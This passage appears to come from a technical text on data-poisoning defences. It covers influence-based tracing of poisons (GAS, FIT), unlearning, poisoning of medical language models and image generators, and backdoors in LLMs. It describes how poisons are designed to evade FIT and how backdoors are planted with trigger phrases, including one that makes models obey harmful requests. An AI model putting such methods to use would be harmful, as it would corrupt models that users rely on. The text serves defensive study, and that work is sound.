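Hammoudeh and Lowd tested these methods on a deliberately easy problem. They trained networks to tell frogs from planes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "plane". Networks trained only on the photographs classified zeros almost at random, but those also trained on the 150 zeros always classified new zeros as planes, so the added zeros were clearly responsible. Yet no existing method consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest.

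The cause is that these methods favour examples with a high training loss. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the product of two parts:

$$\nabla_w \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial w}$$

where $a$ is the network's raw output. The first part shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the example's label. With two classes and the standard loss, its size is one minus the probability given to that label. It is 0.4 when the probability is 60%, but only 0.0004 when the probability is 99.96%.

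Poisons often have a very low loss because they resemble one another, so a network that has learned some of them can easily learn the rest. In the test, the zeros' losses were generally several orders of magnitude smaller than the photographs' losses. Because the network has learned the zeros so well, an ordinary estimate assigns them little importance.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. They call the result *gradient aggregated similarity*, or GAS:

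$$\text{GAS}(z_i, z_t) = \sum_{s} \frac{\eta_s}{b} \left\langle \frac{g_i^{(s)}}{\lVert g_i^{(s)} \rVert},\, \frac{g_t^{(s)}}{\lVert g_t^{(s)} \rVert} \right\rangle$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the test sample's gradient is (1, 0). A clean example has the gradient (3, 4) and a poison has (0.01, 0). Their inner products with the test gradient are 3 and 0.01, so under TracInCP the clean example is 300 times as influential as the poison. Scaling the gradients to length 1 changes these values to 0.6 for the clean example and 1 for the poison.

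A variant called GAS-L scales the gradient of each layer separately, because a few layers can otherwise dominate. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length.

Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that large gradients do move a model further, and the correction makes GAS ignore this. GAS is therefore better understood as a measure of whether two examples push the weights in the same direction than as an estimate of the effect of removing one. That makes it well suited to gradient matching, whose poisons imitate the target's gradient, although Hammoudeh and Lowd didn't test that attack.

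The correction made a large difference on real attacks. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) measures how well a method ranks the poisons for a known target, and is 1 if every poison ranks above every clean example. Across eight reviews in an attack on a language model that classifies film reviews, TracInCP scored between 0.01 and 0.63, influence functions scored at most 0.01, and GAS scored at least 0.98.

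### From influence to a suspect

Hammoudeh and Lowd use GAS or GAS-L in a procedure for finding targets, which they call FIT:

1. Choose the test samples to examine, such as the protected set.
2. For each one, calculate the influence of every training example. This list is the sample's *influence vector*, $v$.
3. Turn each influence into an anomaly score, $\sigma_i = (v_i - \text{med}(v))/Q(v)$, where $\text{med}(v)$ is the median and $Q(v)$ measures how spread out the influences are.
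4. Record the $\kappa$-th highest anomaly score, where $\kappa$ is a small number such as 10.
5. Rank the test samples by this score. The sample at the top is the most likely target.
6. Remove the training examples whose anomaly scores for that sample reach a chosen cut-off, and retrain the model.
7. If the sample still gets the suspect label, recalculate the influences, lower the cut-off if necessary, and repeat. Stop when the label changes.

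The mean and standard deviation would be a poor choice for step 3, because the poisons themselves could distort both. The median and $Q$ are robust: up to about half of the values can be extreme without making either meaningless. $Q$ comes from the gaps between all pairs of influences:

$$Q = 2.2219 \cdot \big\{|v_i - v_j| : i < j\big\}_{(r)}, \qquad r = \binom{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1}{2}$$

The subscript $(r)$ means the $r$-th smallest gap, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The constant makes $Q$ agree with the standard deviation when the influences are normally distributed.

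Take two test samples and a training set of nine examples. There are 36 gaps between pairs of influences, and $r = 10$:

| Test sample | Influences | Median | Tenth-smallest gap | $Q$ | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 20, 22 | 1 | 2 | 4.44 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary sample | −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 22 | 1 | 2 | 4.44 | 4.7 | 0.7 |

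For the target, the influence of 22 gives a score of (22 − 1)/4.44, or 4.7. With the mean and standard deviation, the same poison would score only 1.8, because the two poisons raise both. The ordinary sample also has one very influential training example, perhaps a near-duplicate, so its highest score equals the target's. With $\kappa = 2$, FIT compares the second-highest scores, and the target's is clearly higher.

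Influences can be distributed differently from class to class. When there are several classes, FIT therefore works better if the defender calculates the median and $Q$ only from training examples with the test sample's predicted label, and compares the sample only with others that received that label.

### Results on four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on two backdoors and two targeted attacks without a trigger. The speech backdoor is a burst of white noise that makes a network classify each spoken digit as the next one. The vision backdoor adds a small pattern to CIFAR-10 photographs. The text attack inserts altered phrases into the training data to change the predicted sentiment of one film review. The vision attack without a trigger, which Peri and colleagues also tested, is the forerunner of bullseye polytope.

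FIT first had to find the targets. Each test of the vision poisoning attack mixed one target with 450 other samples. With a single target, AUPRC is one divided by the target's rank. GAS averaged 0.83, so the target came first in between 65% and 83% of trials. Hammoudeh and Lowd convert a score of 0.8 into an average rank of 1.25, but the average rank could be much higher, because the average of the inverse ranks doesn't determine it. Ranking the same samples by the model's confidence scored no more than 0.015, whether the most or the least confident came first. GAS averaged about 0.98 on the text attack and at least 0.94 on both backdoor attacks.

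GAS-L did better than GAS on the vision backdoor but averaged only 0.48 on the vision poisoning attack. A defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect would do well to run both, since they use the same gradients.

All of these tests included a real target. FIT always ranks some sample highest, even when nobody has attacked the model, so a high rank is only a reason to check the sample's label.

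The table shows what happened when Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the removal step a known target, using GAS:

| Attack | Poison in the training set | Success before | Poisons removed | Clean data removed | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | About 1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 97.7% | 0.0 |
| Vision backdoor | 1.5% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | 96.2% | −0.1 |
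| Text poisoning | 0.07% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | 94.2% | +0.2 |
| Vision poisoning | 0.2% | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 87.1% | 0.0 |

On the vision poisoning attack, GAS removed about five clean images and GAS-L about seven, or 0.03%. Peri and colleagues reported that Deep k-NN, which removes examples whose labels differ from their neighbours', discarded 4.3% of the clean data against the same attack, more than 100 times as much.

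The comparison favors FIT in one respect, because Deep k-NN had no information about the target, whereas these removal tests started from the correct one. Deep k-NN removed all the poisons in Peri and colleagues' test, while GAS left about a third of the poisons in the training set. The remaining poisons may not matter if the defender cares only about that target, but they might if they also affect another prediction.

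Removing the data behind one target can protect other targets that share the same poisons. After Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the data behind a single target of the speech backdoor, the attack's success on all its targets fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS and 6.5% with GAS-L. For the vision backdoor, success fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L. Every target of a backdoor carries the same trigger, so largely the same poisons are behind all of them. A targeted attack on a different photograph would have its own poisons, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit.

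### Zero by construction

After removal, the success rate on the examined targets was zero in all four attacks. This follows from the procedure, which continues until the target no longer has the attacker's label, and Hammoudeh and Lowd call the result tautological. The useful measurements are how much clean data the defender loses and how far accuracy falls.

The guarantee covers one sample in one trained model. It doesn't cover a target that the defender never examined or that FIT ranked too low for the defender to notice. It also doesn't ensure a correct answer, since with ten classes the target could move from the attacker's label to another wrong one.

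Retraining can also change the label by luck. In the test where the attacker wanted a frog classified as a deer, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, and the procedure stopped after removing an average of only 36% of the poisons. Some of the 40% of attacks that failed probably had difficult targets, but others may have failed because of randomness in training. If so, the target's label could change in one retraining run and change back in the next, even on the same data. A cautious defender should retrain several times on the cleaned data before declaring the target safe.

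*TraceGuard* (2026), which filters poison from models trained on both images and text, uses two comparisons that would help here. One discards the same amount of data without selecting the suspicious examples, to show how much of the benefit comes from retraining on less data. The other removes every poisoned example and keeps all the clean data, to show the best result removal could achieve.

### Attackers who plan for FIT

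An attacker who knows about FIT can try to make the poisons look less influential. Some backdoors add a fixed trigger to ordinary images, so the attacker can do this by choosing which images to poison. Hammoudeh and Lowd simulated this by ranking 2,000 candidate images with GAS or GAS-L and poisoning the 150 that seemed least influential. They also gave the attacker the network's random starting weights, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The AUPRC for finding the poisons fell from nearly 1 to between 0.92 and 0.95.

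A stronger attacker can build the defence into the design of the poison. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted the vision poisoning attack to minimise its usual loss plus $\lambda$ times an estimate of the poisons' GAS influence. The attacker faces a conflict, because poisons have to resemble the target to change its label, and that resemblance is also what makes them influential:

| Weight on avoiding detection, $\lambda$ | Attack success |
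|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 63.1% |
| 0.02 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% |

At $\lambda = 0.01$, the attack was almost as successful as before. The score for finding the target fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and the score for ranking the poisons fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The removal step still changed every target's label and discarded an average of 0.05% of the clean data, but it found only 40% of the poisons.

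This is encouraging, but the attacker's graphics card had only 11.5 GB of memory, and optimising against GAS multiplied the attack's memory use by at least 12. The attacker therefore used only 40 poisons and four checkpoints to estimate GAS. The reduction in checkpoints explains why the success rate had already fallen from 77.9% to 64.3% at $\lambda = 0$. An attacker with more memory could estimate GAS better and might evade FIT more often.

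### Turning the removal step against the defender

An attacker may also want FIT to raise a false alarm. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks with a backdoor that makes them label cars as dogs, then added the backdoor's trigger to photographs of dogs. The networks correctly labelled these photographs "dog", and the poisons contributed strongly to that prediction. FIT gave these photographs unusually high scores between 5% and 20% of the time, depending on the trigger.

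If the defender accepts the alarm, the removal step deletes data until a correct label becomes wrong. In the tests, this removed 28–51% of the clean data and lowered accuracy by 6–21 percentage points. The same could happen without an attacker if an ordinary, correctly classified sample reached the top of the ranking.

A person can prevent this by checking the suspect's label before removing anything. This is manageable for a few suspects, which is another advantage of starting from a short list of samples. The defender can also limit how much data the procedure deletes, based on the largest attack they consider realistic, and investigate if it reaches that limit.

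### Where the signal disappears

Hammoudeh and Lowd identify three conditions under which FIT may miss an attack:

- **Very few poisons.** If there are fewer than $\kappa$, the score that FIT records belongs to a clean example.
- **A great deal of poison.** If poisons make up something like 10% of the data, they are too common to count as outliers.
- **Poisons with ordinary influence.** If the attacker can change the label without any poison standing out, there is no abnormal tail to find.

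The most exposed samples are by definition the ones that need the least poison, so attacks on them may be too small for FIT to detect. With $\kappa = 10$, for example, FIT might overlook the handwritten 0 whose predicted label Gupta and colleagues could change by altering two training labels. A lower $\kappa$ helps with small attacks but makes ordinary samples with a few near-duplicates look more suspicious.

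For the text attack, which used 50 poisons, the target-finding score with GAS varied by only about 2% as $\kappa$ ranged from 1 to 25. For the speech backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd reduced $\kappa$ whenever there were fewer than ten poisons, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the size of the attack. Even so, the average score for two pairs of digits fell from 0.96 with 30 backdoored recordings to 0.80 with ten.

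Large attacks may be less of a problem once the defender has found the target. In another test, Hammoudeh and Lowd poisoned 10% of the vision training set and weakened the trigger. GAS remained good at finding even the least influential tenth of the poisons. But GAS was given the target in that test, so the result doesn't show that FIT could have identified it.

### The cost of examining a sample

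FIT compares every test sample with every training example at every checkpoint, so the work grows with the number of samples examined. In the vision poisoning test, examining one sample alone took 6.7 hours on an NVIDIA Tesla K80, an older graphics card. Examining 135 together took about 35 minutes per sample, because the defender could reuse the training examples' gradients.

At that rate, a protected set of 100 samples would take about two and a half days, while all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about eight months. Using newer cards or dividing the work among many of them would shorten both times, but the full test set would still need 100 times as much computation. FIT is therefore much more practical for a chosen set of predictions than for every prediction a model might make. Deep k-NN, by comparison, needed only about four minutes to check the whole training set.

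Hammoudeh and Lowd took a shortcut for the large language model in the text attack, ranking all the samples roughly with very few checkpoints and then running the full calculation on only the most suspicious tenth or so. They saw no meaningful loss in performance, but a target missed in the rough ranking never gets the full calculation. In separate tests of vision poisoning, the final checkpoint alone was noticeably worse at finding the poisons than several checkpoints together, so the shortcut may be riskier there.

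### Later work on tracing

More recent research uses influence to find poison in other kinds of models, but it often relies on features that targeted attacks without a trigger lack. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) studies models that identify the website someone is visiting from traffic patterns on an anonymous network. Its method assumes the trainer has already found a few suspicious predictions, and looks for the training examples that influenced them most. It then slightly alters each suspicious test point and recalculates the influences. The influence of backdoored examples changes much more than that of clean ones, because the fixed trigger doesn't adapt to the alteration. This difference may not appear with poisons that imitate an unaltered target, because they have no trigger.

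*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) looks for poison in models that summarise text. It calculates each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the highest-scoring examples to a second filter, which checks their meaning. Averaging makes sense when the poison biases summaries in general. But a targeted poison might strongly affect one document and barely affect the other 999, so its average influence would be too low to stand out.

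The method also assumes that poisons have unusually large influence scores because they contradict the rest of the data, for example by pairing a positive document with a negative summary. Hammoudeh and Lowd, however, found that ordinary influence estimates for poisons are too low. Both can be true, since a model may struggle to learn contradictory examples but quickly learn a group of similar ones. A defender can't tell in advance which kind an attacker will use.

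Influence also varies with the randomness in training, so an example that seems important in one run may not in another. Using several checkpoints only partly solves this problem because they all come from the same run. *f-INE* (2025) measures influence with a statistical test that accounts for this randomness. Its experiments include finding mislabelled images and tracing a language model's biased opinions to poisoned training instructions.

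*TraceGuard* compares several features of training examples with their estimated influence in three attacks. No single feature tracked influence equally well in all three, so a substitute for gradients that takes less compute and works on one attack may not work on another.

### Repair without retraining

FIT retrains the model after each round of removal, which may take too much computation for a large model. *Machine unlearning* is meant to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in the training set. Some methods continue training on the remaining data, some reverse the learning steps for the unwanted examples, and some retrain only the last few layers.

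*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tests seven unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each the complete list of poisons and a fairly generous amount of computation. The attacks included gradient matching on image classifiers. No method could undo all the attacks, and a method's success depended on the attack and the task. The researchers conclude that unlearning shows some promise but currently offers little advantage over retraining.

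They also devised a test for traces that remain after unlearning. They add random noise to some training images and record it. After unlearning, they calculate how the model's loss on the original images, without the noise, would respond to small changes in the pixels, and compare this response with the recorded noise. For a model that never trained on the noisy images, the two would be unrelated on average. If a correlation remains, the model still carries traces of those images. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that poison is a good test of unlearning, because a model can stop reproducing the deleted examples and still behave as it learned to from them.

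Low training loss also causes trouble for unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on the 1,000 training examples a model had learned best, as measured by the lowest loss, and every method failed. Poisons can be among the lowest-loss examples, so a defender may need to remove the data that these methods handle worst.

### When the defender finds only some of the poison

Retraining removes all influence of the deleted examples, but not of poisons the defender hasn't found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, identifying 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough for retraining to remove the harm. FIT found less than 80% of the poisons in the vision poisoning attack. It can still change its target's label because it keeps removing data until the label changes, but it doesn't do this for other predictions.

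Some methods that edit the model's weights work better than retraining in this situation. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) identifies the weights that matter much more for the known poisons than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. In the same tests, it removed a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisons. The known and unknown poisons presumably rely on many of the same weights, because they all train the model to respond to the same trigger.

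*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved on SSD, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. According to *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), Potion changes more and more weights until the model's accuracy on the known poisons falls below a set level, which is treated as a sign that the backdoor is gone.

That stopping rule suits poisons with wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, so a fall in accuracy on the poisons could mean that the model has worsened. A defender who has identified the target could instead stop when the target's label changes, as FIT does. This might combine FIT's precise signal with a repair that doesn't depend on finding every poison, but it would need testing on attacks without a trigger.

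### When deleting data activates an attack

Deleting data can also enable an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues, in *Hidden Poison*, describe an attacker who adds poison together with other examples that cancel its effect. The trained model behaves normally, so checking its predictions doesn't reveal the poison. The attacker then asks the model's owner to delete the cancelling examples, and the poison takes effect in the next version of the model. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) develops a related attack in which an unlearning request strengthens a backdoor that was previously hard to notice.

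Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that, instead of retraining, the defender could use *certified deletion*, which provably removes an example's effect on certain kinds of models. But *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker can design training examples to make this kind of deletion much slower, which removes part of its advantage over retraining.

FIT also deletes data, and each round produces a new model with new predictions. A protected sample that looked safe before a repair may not be safe afterward, so the defender should re-examine the whole protected set, including the samples FIT ranked near the bottom.

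## Protecting high-risk topics in language and image-generation models

A defender of a chatbot or an image generator has to protect a whole topic, such as a medical subject, a public figure, or the word "dog" in prompts for pictures. An image classifier gives each picture one label, so its defender can list the pictures that matter and check their labels. Chatbots and image generators have no fixed list of inputs. People can ask about the same vaccine in thousands of ways and get a different answer each time, and an attacker can try to spread a false claim about it without picking one wording in advance.

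Exposure is also harder to estimate, because EPA and poisoning distance both require a fixed input and a fixed set of labels, which free text doesn't have. Researchers have instead examined how much of the training data concerns a topic and who could have tampered with it.

### Medical topics and unvetted text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. They sorted its 22 sources by how easily someone could have added false information when the text was collected. They classed 15 as "stable" because reviewers, public bodies or moderators control what goes in. The other seven, including YouTube subtitles and Common Crawl, which copies pages from the open web, were "vulnerable". Most of the medical terms they counted came from two PubMed collections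 of medical research, but Common Crawl contributed a significant number.

The classification involves some judgement. Alber and colleagues classify Wikipedia as stable, although they acknowledge that vandalism of its less popular articles may go unnoticed. The counts show where an attacker could add false text, but not how much they would need.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles, replaced some of the text in The Pile with them, and trained models on the result. People then judged what the models wrote about medical topics. The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments a model learns from), in a model with 4 billion parameters. That model trained on about 105 billion tokens, so the dose was about a million tokens, or fewer than 2,000 articles of average length. At the price the researchers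 paid, these would cost a few dollars.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so those tests would have missed the damage.

Alber and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the models to follow evidence-based medicine, giving them a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and training them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. But the models had never been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on an ordinary chatbot.

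### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

Their own countermeasure leaves the model as it is and checks what it writes. It compares each answer with a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as triplets such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". The one they used holds 416,302 triplets about 21,706 medical concepts. The check works as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from the answer and writes each one as a triplet.
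2. A smaller language model matches the terms in each triplet to the concepts and relations in the graph that are closest in meaning.
3. If the graph contains the matched triplet, the claim passes. Otherwise, the program flags it as potentially harmful.
4. If the claim is negative, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for it.

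The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These results look better than they would in practice because most of the test passages were harmful. Together with the overall accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about seven in ten test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If 5% of a medical chatbot's answers were harmful, a check with the same error rates would catch 46 of the 50 harmful answers in every 1,000 but also flag about 500 harmless ones.

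The lookup itself causes few of these mistakes. In a test on triplets taken directly from the graph, with some scrambled to make them false, it caught 98.8% of the false ones and raised no false alarms. Most of the errors must therefore come from turning ordinary prose into triplets, or from true facts that the graph doesn't contain. The choice of graph also matters, since a second one, from the US National Institutes of Health, contained only about 11% of the true relationships in the test.

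Some harmful advice would be hard to catch even with a complete graph. Triplets of this kind can't record doses or exceptions, so an answer could recommend the right drug in a dangerous amount and still pass. They also can't show that an answer left out a warning.

NYU Langone, the health system where some of the researchers work, says the check runs in near-real time on consumer hardware and works with any model. The tested version also needed GPT-4 to extract the claims. The check's main requirement is a reliable database of facts about the topic. Medicine has several, but a defender trying to block false claims about a politician would probably have to build one.

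### Image concepts with few training examples

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that these models are easier to poison than the size of their training sets suggests, because an attacker corrupting one concept has to outweigh only the pictures related to it. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, they found that more than 92% of the nouns used in captions each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures.

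A simple attack on "dog" adds pictures of cats with captions about dogs to the training data. Shan and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a model they trained from scratch on a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept they attacked. After they added 500 mismatched pictures, human judges said 82% of the images the model generated did not match the prompt.

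Mismatched captions are easy to detect, so the researchers also designed Nightshade, an attack whose pictures match their captions. The attacker asks an image generator for a typical picture of a cat, then, as in feature collision, slightly alters a real photograph of a dog until its features resemble the cat's. The attacker also chooses captions that focus on dogs, so that the poisons all push training in the same direction. Across four models, 50 of these pictures gave a success rate of about 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

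These rates count any image that a classifier does not recognise as the concept, whatever the image shows instead. This is a looser standard than the attack success rate for classifiers, and even clean models produced such images up to 8% of the time.

The simple attack worked better on concepts with fewer related pictures, and the number of related pictures predicted success better than the number of captions containing the exact word. "Neon" and "anime" appear in similar shares of captions (0.024% and 0.027%), but 0.93% of the pictures are related to neon and 0.036% to anime. A defender who counted only the words would rate the two as about equally exposed.

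In the model trained from scratch, the number of Nightshade pictures needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2% of them. A concept with 10,000 related pictures would therefore take about 200 poisoned pictures. This rule doesn't apply to a model that has already been trained and is being updated. The three such models had seen an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept, 2% of which is nearly 20,000, but 200 poisoned pictures were enough when Shan and colleagues updated the models with 100,000 new pictures. A defender should therefore count a concept's pictures in each update as well as in the original training set.

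Protecting one word may not be enough, because Nightshade also affects related concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures of dragons and imitations of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. A defender would need to protect such related concepts too.

Xu and colleagues looked for similar differences in another kind of attack, which teaches an image generator the style of a copyrighted picture without showing it that picture. The attacker hides the style in another image that looks harmless. The attack worked with a drawing of a German riverside in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but failed with a picture in the same style and a much simpler layout. It also failed when the researchers heavily blurred the disguise image. They conclude that difficulty varies between targets in image generators too. But they tried only two copyrighted pictures, which isn't enough to show that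 layout made the difference, and the blurring changed the poison rather than the target. The experiment also doesn't give a defender a way to rank pictures by how easy they are to attack.

### A near-constant number of poisons

Language models train on so much text that even a tiny percentage of it would be a lot for an attacker to write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with the training set. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models, as is usual. Each poisoned document contained a short passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded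 if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same percentage for both, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

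Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

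The near-constant count is another reason to distrust poison budgets given as percentages. The 0.001% in Alber and colleagues' experiment, for example, applies to one model and one dataset. If the number of articles needed stays the same as datasets grow, the percentage needed for a larger model would be much lower.

A voting ensemble would need at least 500 models to certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents, and training that many large language models is unrealistic.

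These experiments involved backdoors, and the result may not hold for false claims about a well-known topic. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so no clean examples train the model to respond to it differently. But a model trained on a false claim about a vaccine also trains on all the accurate text about that vaccine, which works against the claim. This could explain why Nightshade needed more poison as the number of clean pictures grew, while the number of documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant.

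Some evidence suggests that a near-constant number of poisoned examples can also be enough without a trigger. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that uses feedback from users to teach a model false news headlines about well-known entities. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers varied the amount of ordinary feedback. Most of the ordinary feedback was probably unrelated to the false headlines, so it wouldn't have corrected them.

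An attacker may need much more poisoned data when true and false statements compete directly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained language models on true facts paired with false versions. At poisoning ratios of 50–100%, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from true to false, while overall performance held up. A defender judging how exposed a topic is would therefore want to know how much accurate text about it is in the training data.

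### Which facts are most exposed?

By that reasoning, obscure topics should be the most exposed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that less widely used languages may be at particular risk, because an attacker could more easily produce a large share of their web text. In medicine, Alber and colleagues found that names of specific drugs were among the rarest terms in The Pile, while depression and strokes were among the most common. They did not compare how much poison rare and common terms needed.

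In the most direct study of which facts are vulnerable, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. After they fine-tuned four language models on false facts, all four were more likely to get popular facts wrong than less popular ones, among other facts they had previously answered correctly. The study used a network of 432,562 facts and measured a fact's popularity by how many facts share its answer. A fact whose answer is "Paris" is popular, for example, because many questions have that answer.

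The two results can both be true because they concern different kinds of damage. Shan and colleagues measured how hard it was to corrupt the concept they attacked, while Zhang and colleagues measured side effects on facts they had not tried to change. A popular fact could be hard to overturn directly but easy to damage by accident, because it is connected to many others.

Zhang and colleagues also used their ranking to build a defence, PopAnchor. It picks a small set of popular facts, called anchors, and penalises the model during an update if its answers about them change:

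$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{x \in \mathcal{A}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{clean}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the new data, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of anchor questions. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the updated model's answer probabilities, $P_{\text{edited}}$, have moved from the original model's, $P_{\text{clean}}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.1 in the experiments.

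The table shows what share of previously correct facts became wrong in one model, averaged over facts between one and five links away from the false one:

| Anchors | Facts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| Random | 74.7% |
| Rare | 71.6% |
| Popular | 68.0% |

Popular anchors worked best, but rare ones provided about two-thirds of the benefit, so much of the improvement came from having anchors at all. The damage was also far greater than a targeted attacker would want, because ordinary testing should reveal an attack that makes four in five nearby facts wrong.

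PopAnchor also protects facts other than its anchors, even though Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose the anchors from unrelated parts of the network. A defender could instead use high-risk facts, such as which drugs are dangerous together, as the anchors. This seems promising because the penalty would apply to those facts directly, but it would need testing against an attacker who targets them. The method also requires an original model that the defender trusts, so it can protect an update but can't help if the original training data was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues warn that favouring popular facts could leave rare ones with less protection.

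Two other studies offer only tentative evidence about which topics are exposed. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), attempts to bias models towards 30 public figures tended to work better for people the model already rated as more admirable, but this pattern was weak, and noisy in the largest of the three models. *PoisonForge* (2026) suggests that an attack's success may depend on how often the term the attacker wants to insert appears in ordinary text. Its examples range from "birds", with 147 million appearances, to "Michael Jackson", with 6 million, but they also differ in other ways that could affect the results.

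No one has yet shown that ranking topics by exposure identifies the best ones to protect against a targeted attack. For now, a defender has more reason to choose topics by the harm a false answer would cause.

### Testing more than the direct question

Once a defender has chosen a topic, testing the model with direct factual questions about it can mislead, as Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight language models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital over the true one at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and used a fixed rule to pick the capital from eight options based on the answers. This method picked the false capital only 2.7–21.3% of the time.

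A model could also answer the direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. With fewer false statements, the smallest model still favoured the true capital when asked directly in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

Correcting the facts that poisoned models had learned did not always fix their decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu took models poisoned by replacing true statements in the training data with false ones, and retrained them on true statements until they favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, these models picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while clean models given the same extra training picked it 88.4% of the time. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead,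 accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The 10.8% result comes from only three training runs of one model, so it may not be typical.

Real-world misinformation can also reappear in a model's output without the details that a simple check looks for. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, a model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, so a defender searching for it would have missed more than half.

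Tian and Rizoiu then changed the number and the wording separately. When the training passages gave the correct figure of 24 but described "arrests for arson", 58.3% of the model's answers still claimed arson arrests. When the passages gave the wrong figure but correctly described the charges, none of the answers did. To protect a topic like this, a defender would need to request summaries and briefings as well as facts, and check both the events and the numbers they report.

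## Setting a protection budget: cost, coverage and the attacker's response

A defender who has ranked samples by exposure still has to choose which ones to protect. Exposure is only part of the risk, because nobody may have a reason to attack an exposed sample, and a wrong answer on it may do little harm. The expected loss from leaving sample $i$ unprotected is

$$R_i = a_i \, s_i \, h_i$$

where $a_i$ is the chance that someone attacks the sample, $s_i$ is the chance that the attack succeeds, and $h_i$ is the harm if it does. Exposure scores help only with $s_i$. If protection costs $c_i$ and lowers the chance of success to $s_i'$, each unit of spending saves $a_i(s_i - s_i')h_i / c_i$. A defender with a limited budget should start with the samples for which this value is highest.

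### Sharing out 400 reviews

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,200 applications a month, and staff have time to review 400 of them. In a review, a loan officer decides the case without seeing the model's answer. This stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The bank estimates its risks as follows (the numbers are invented):

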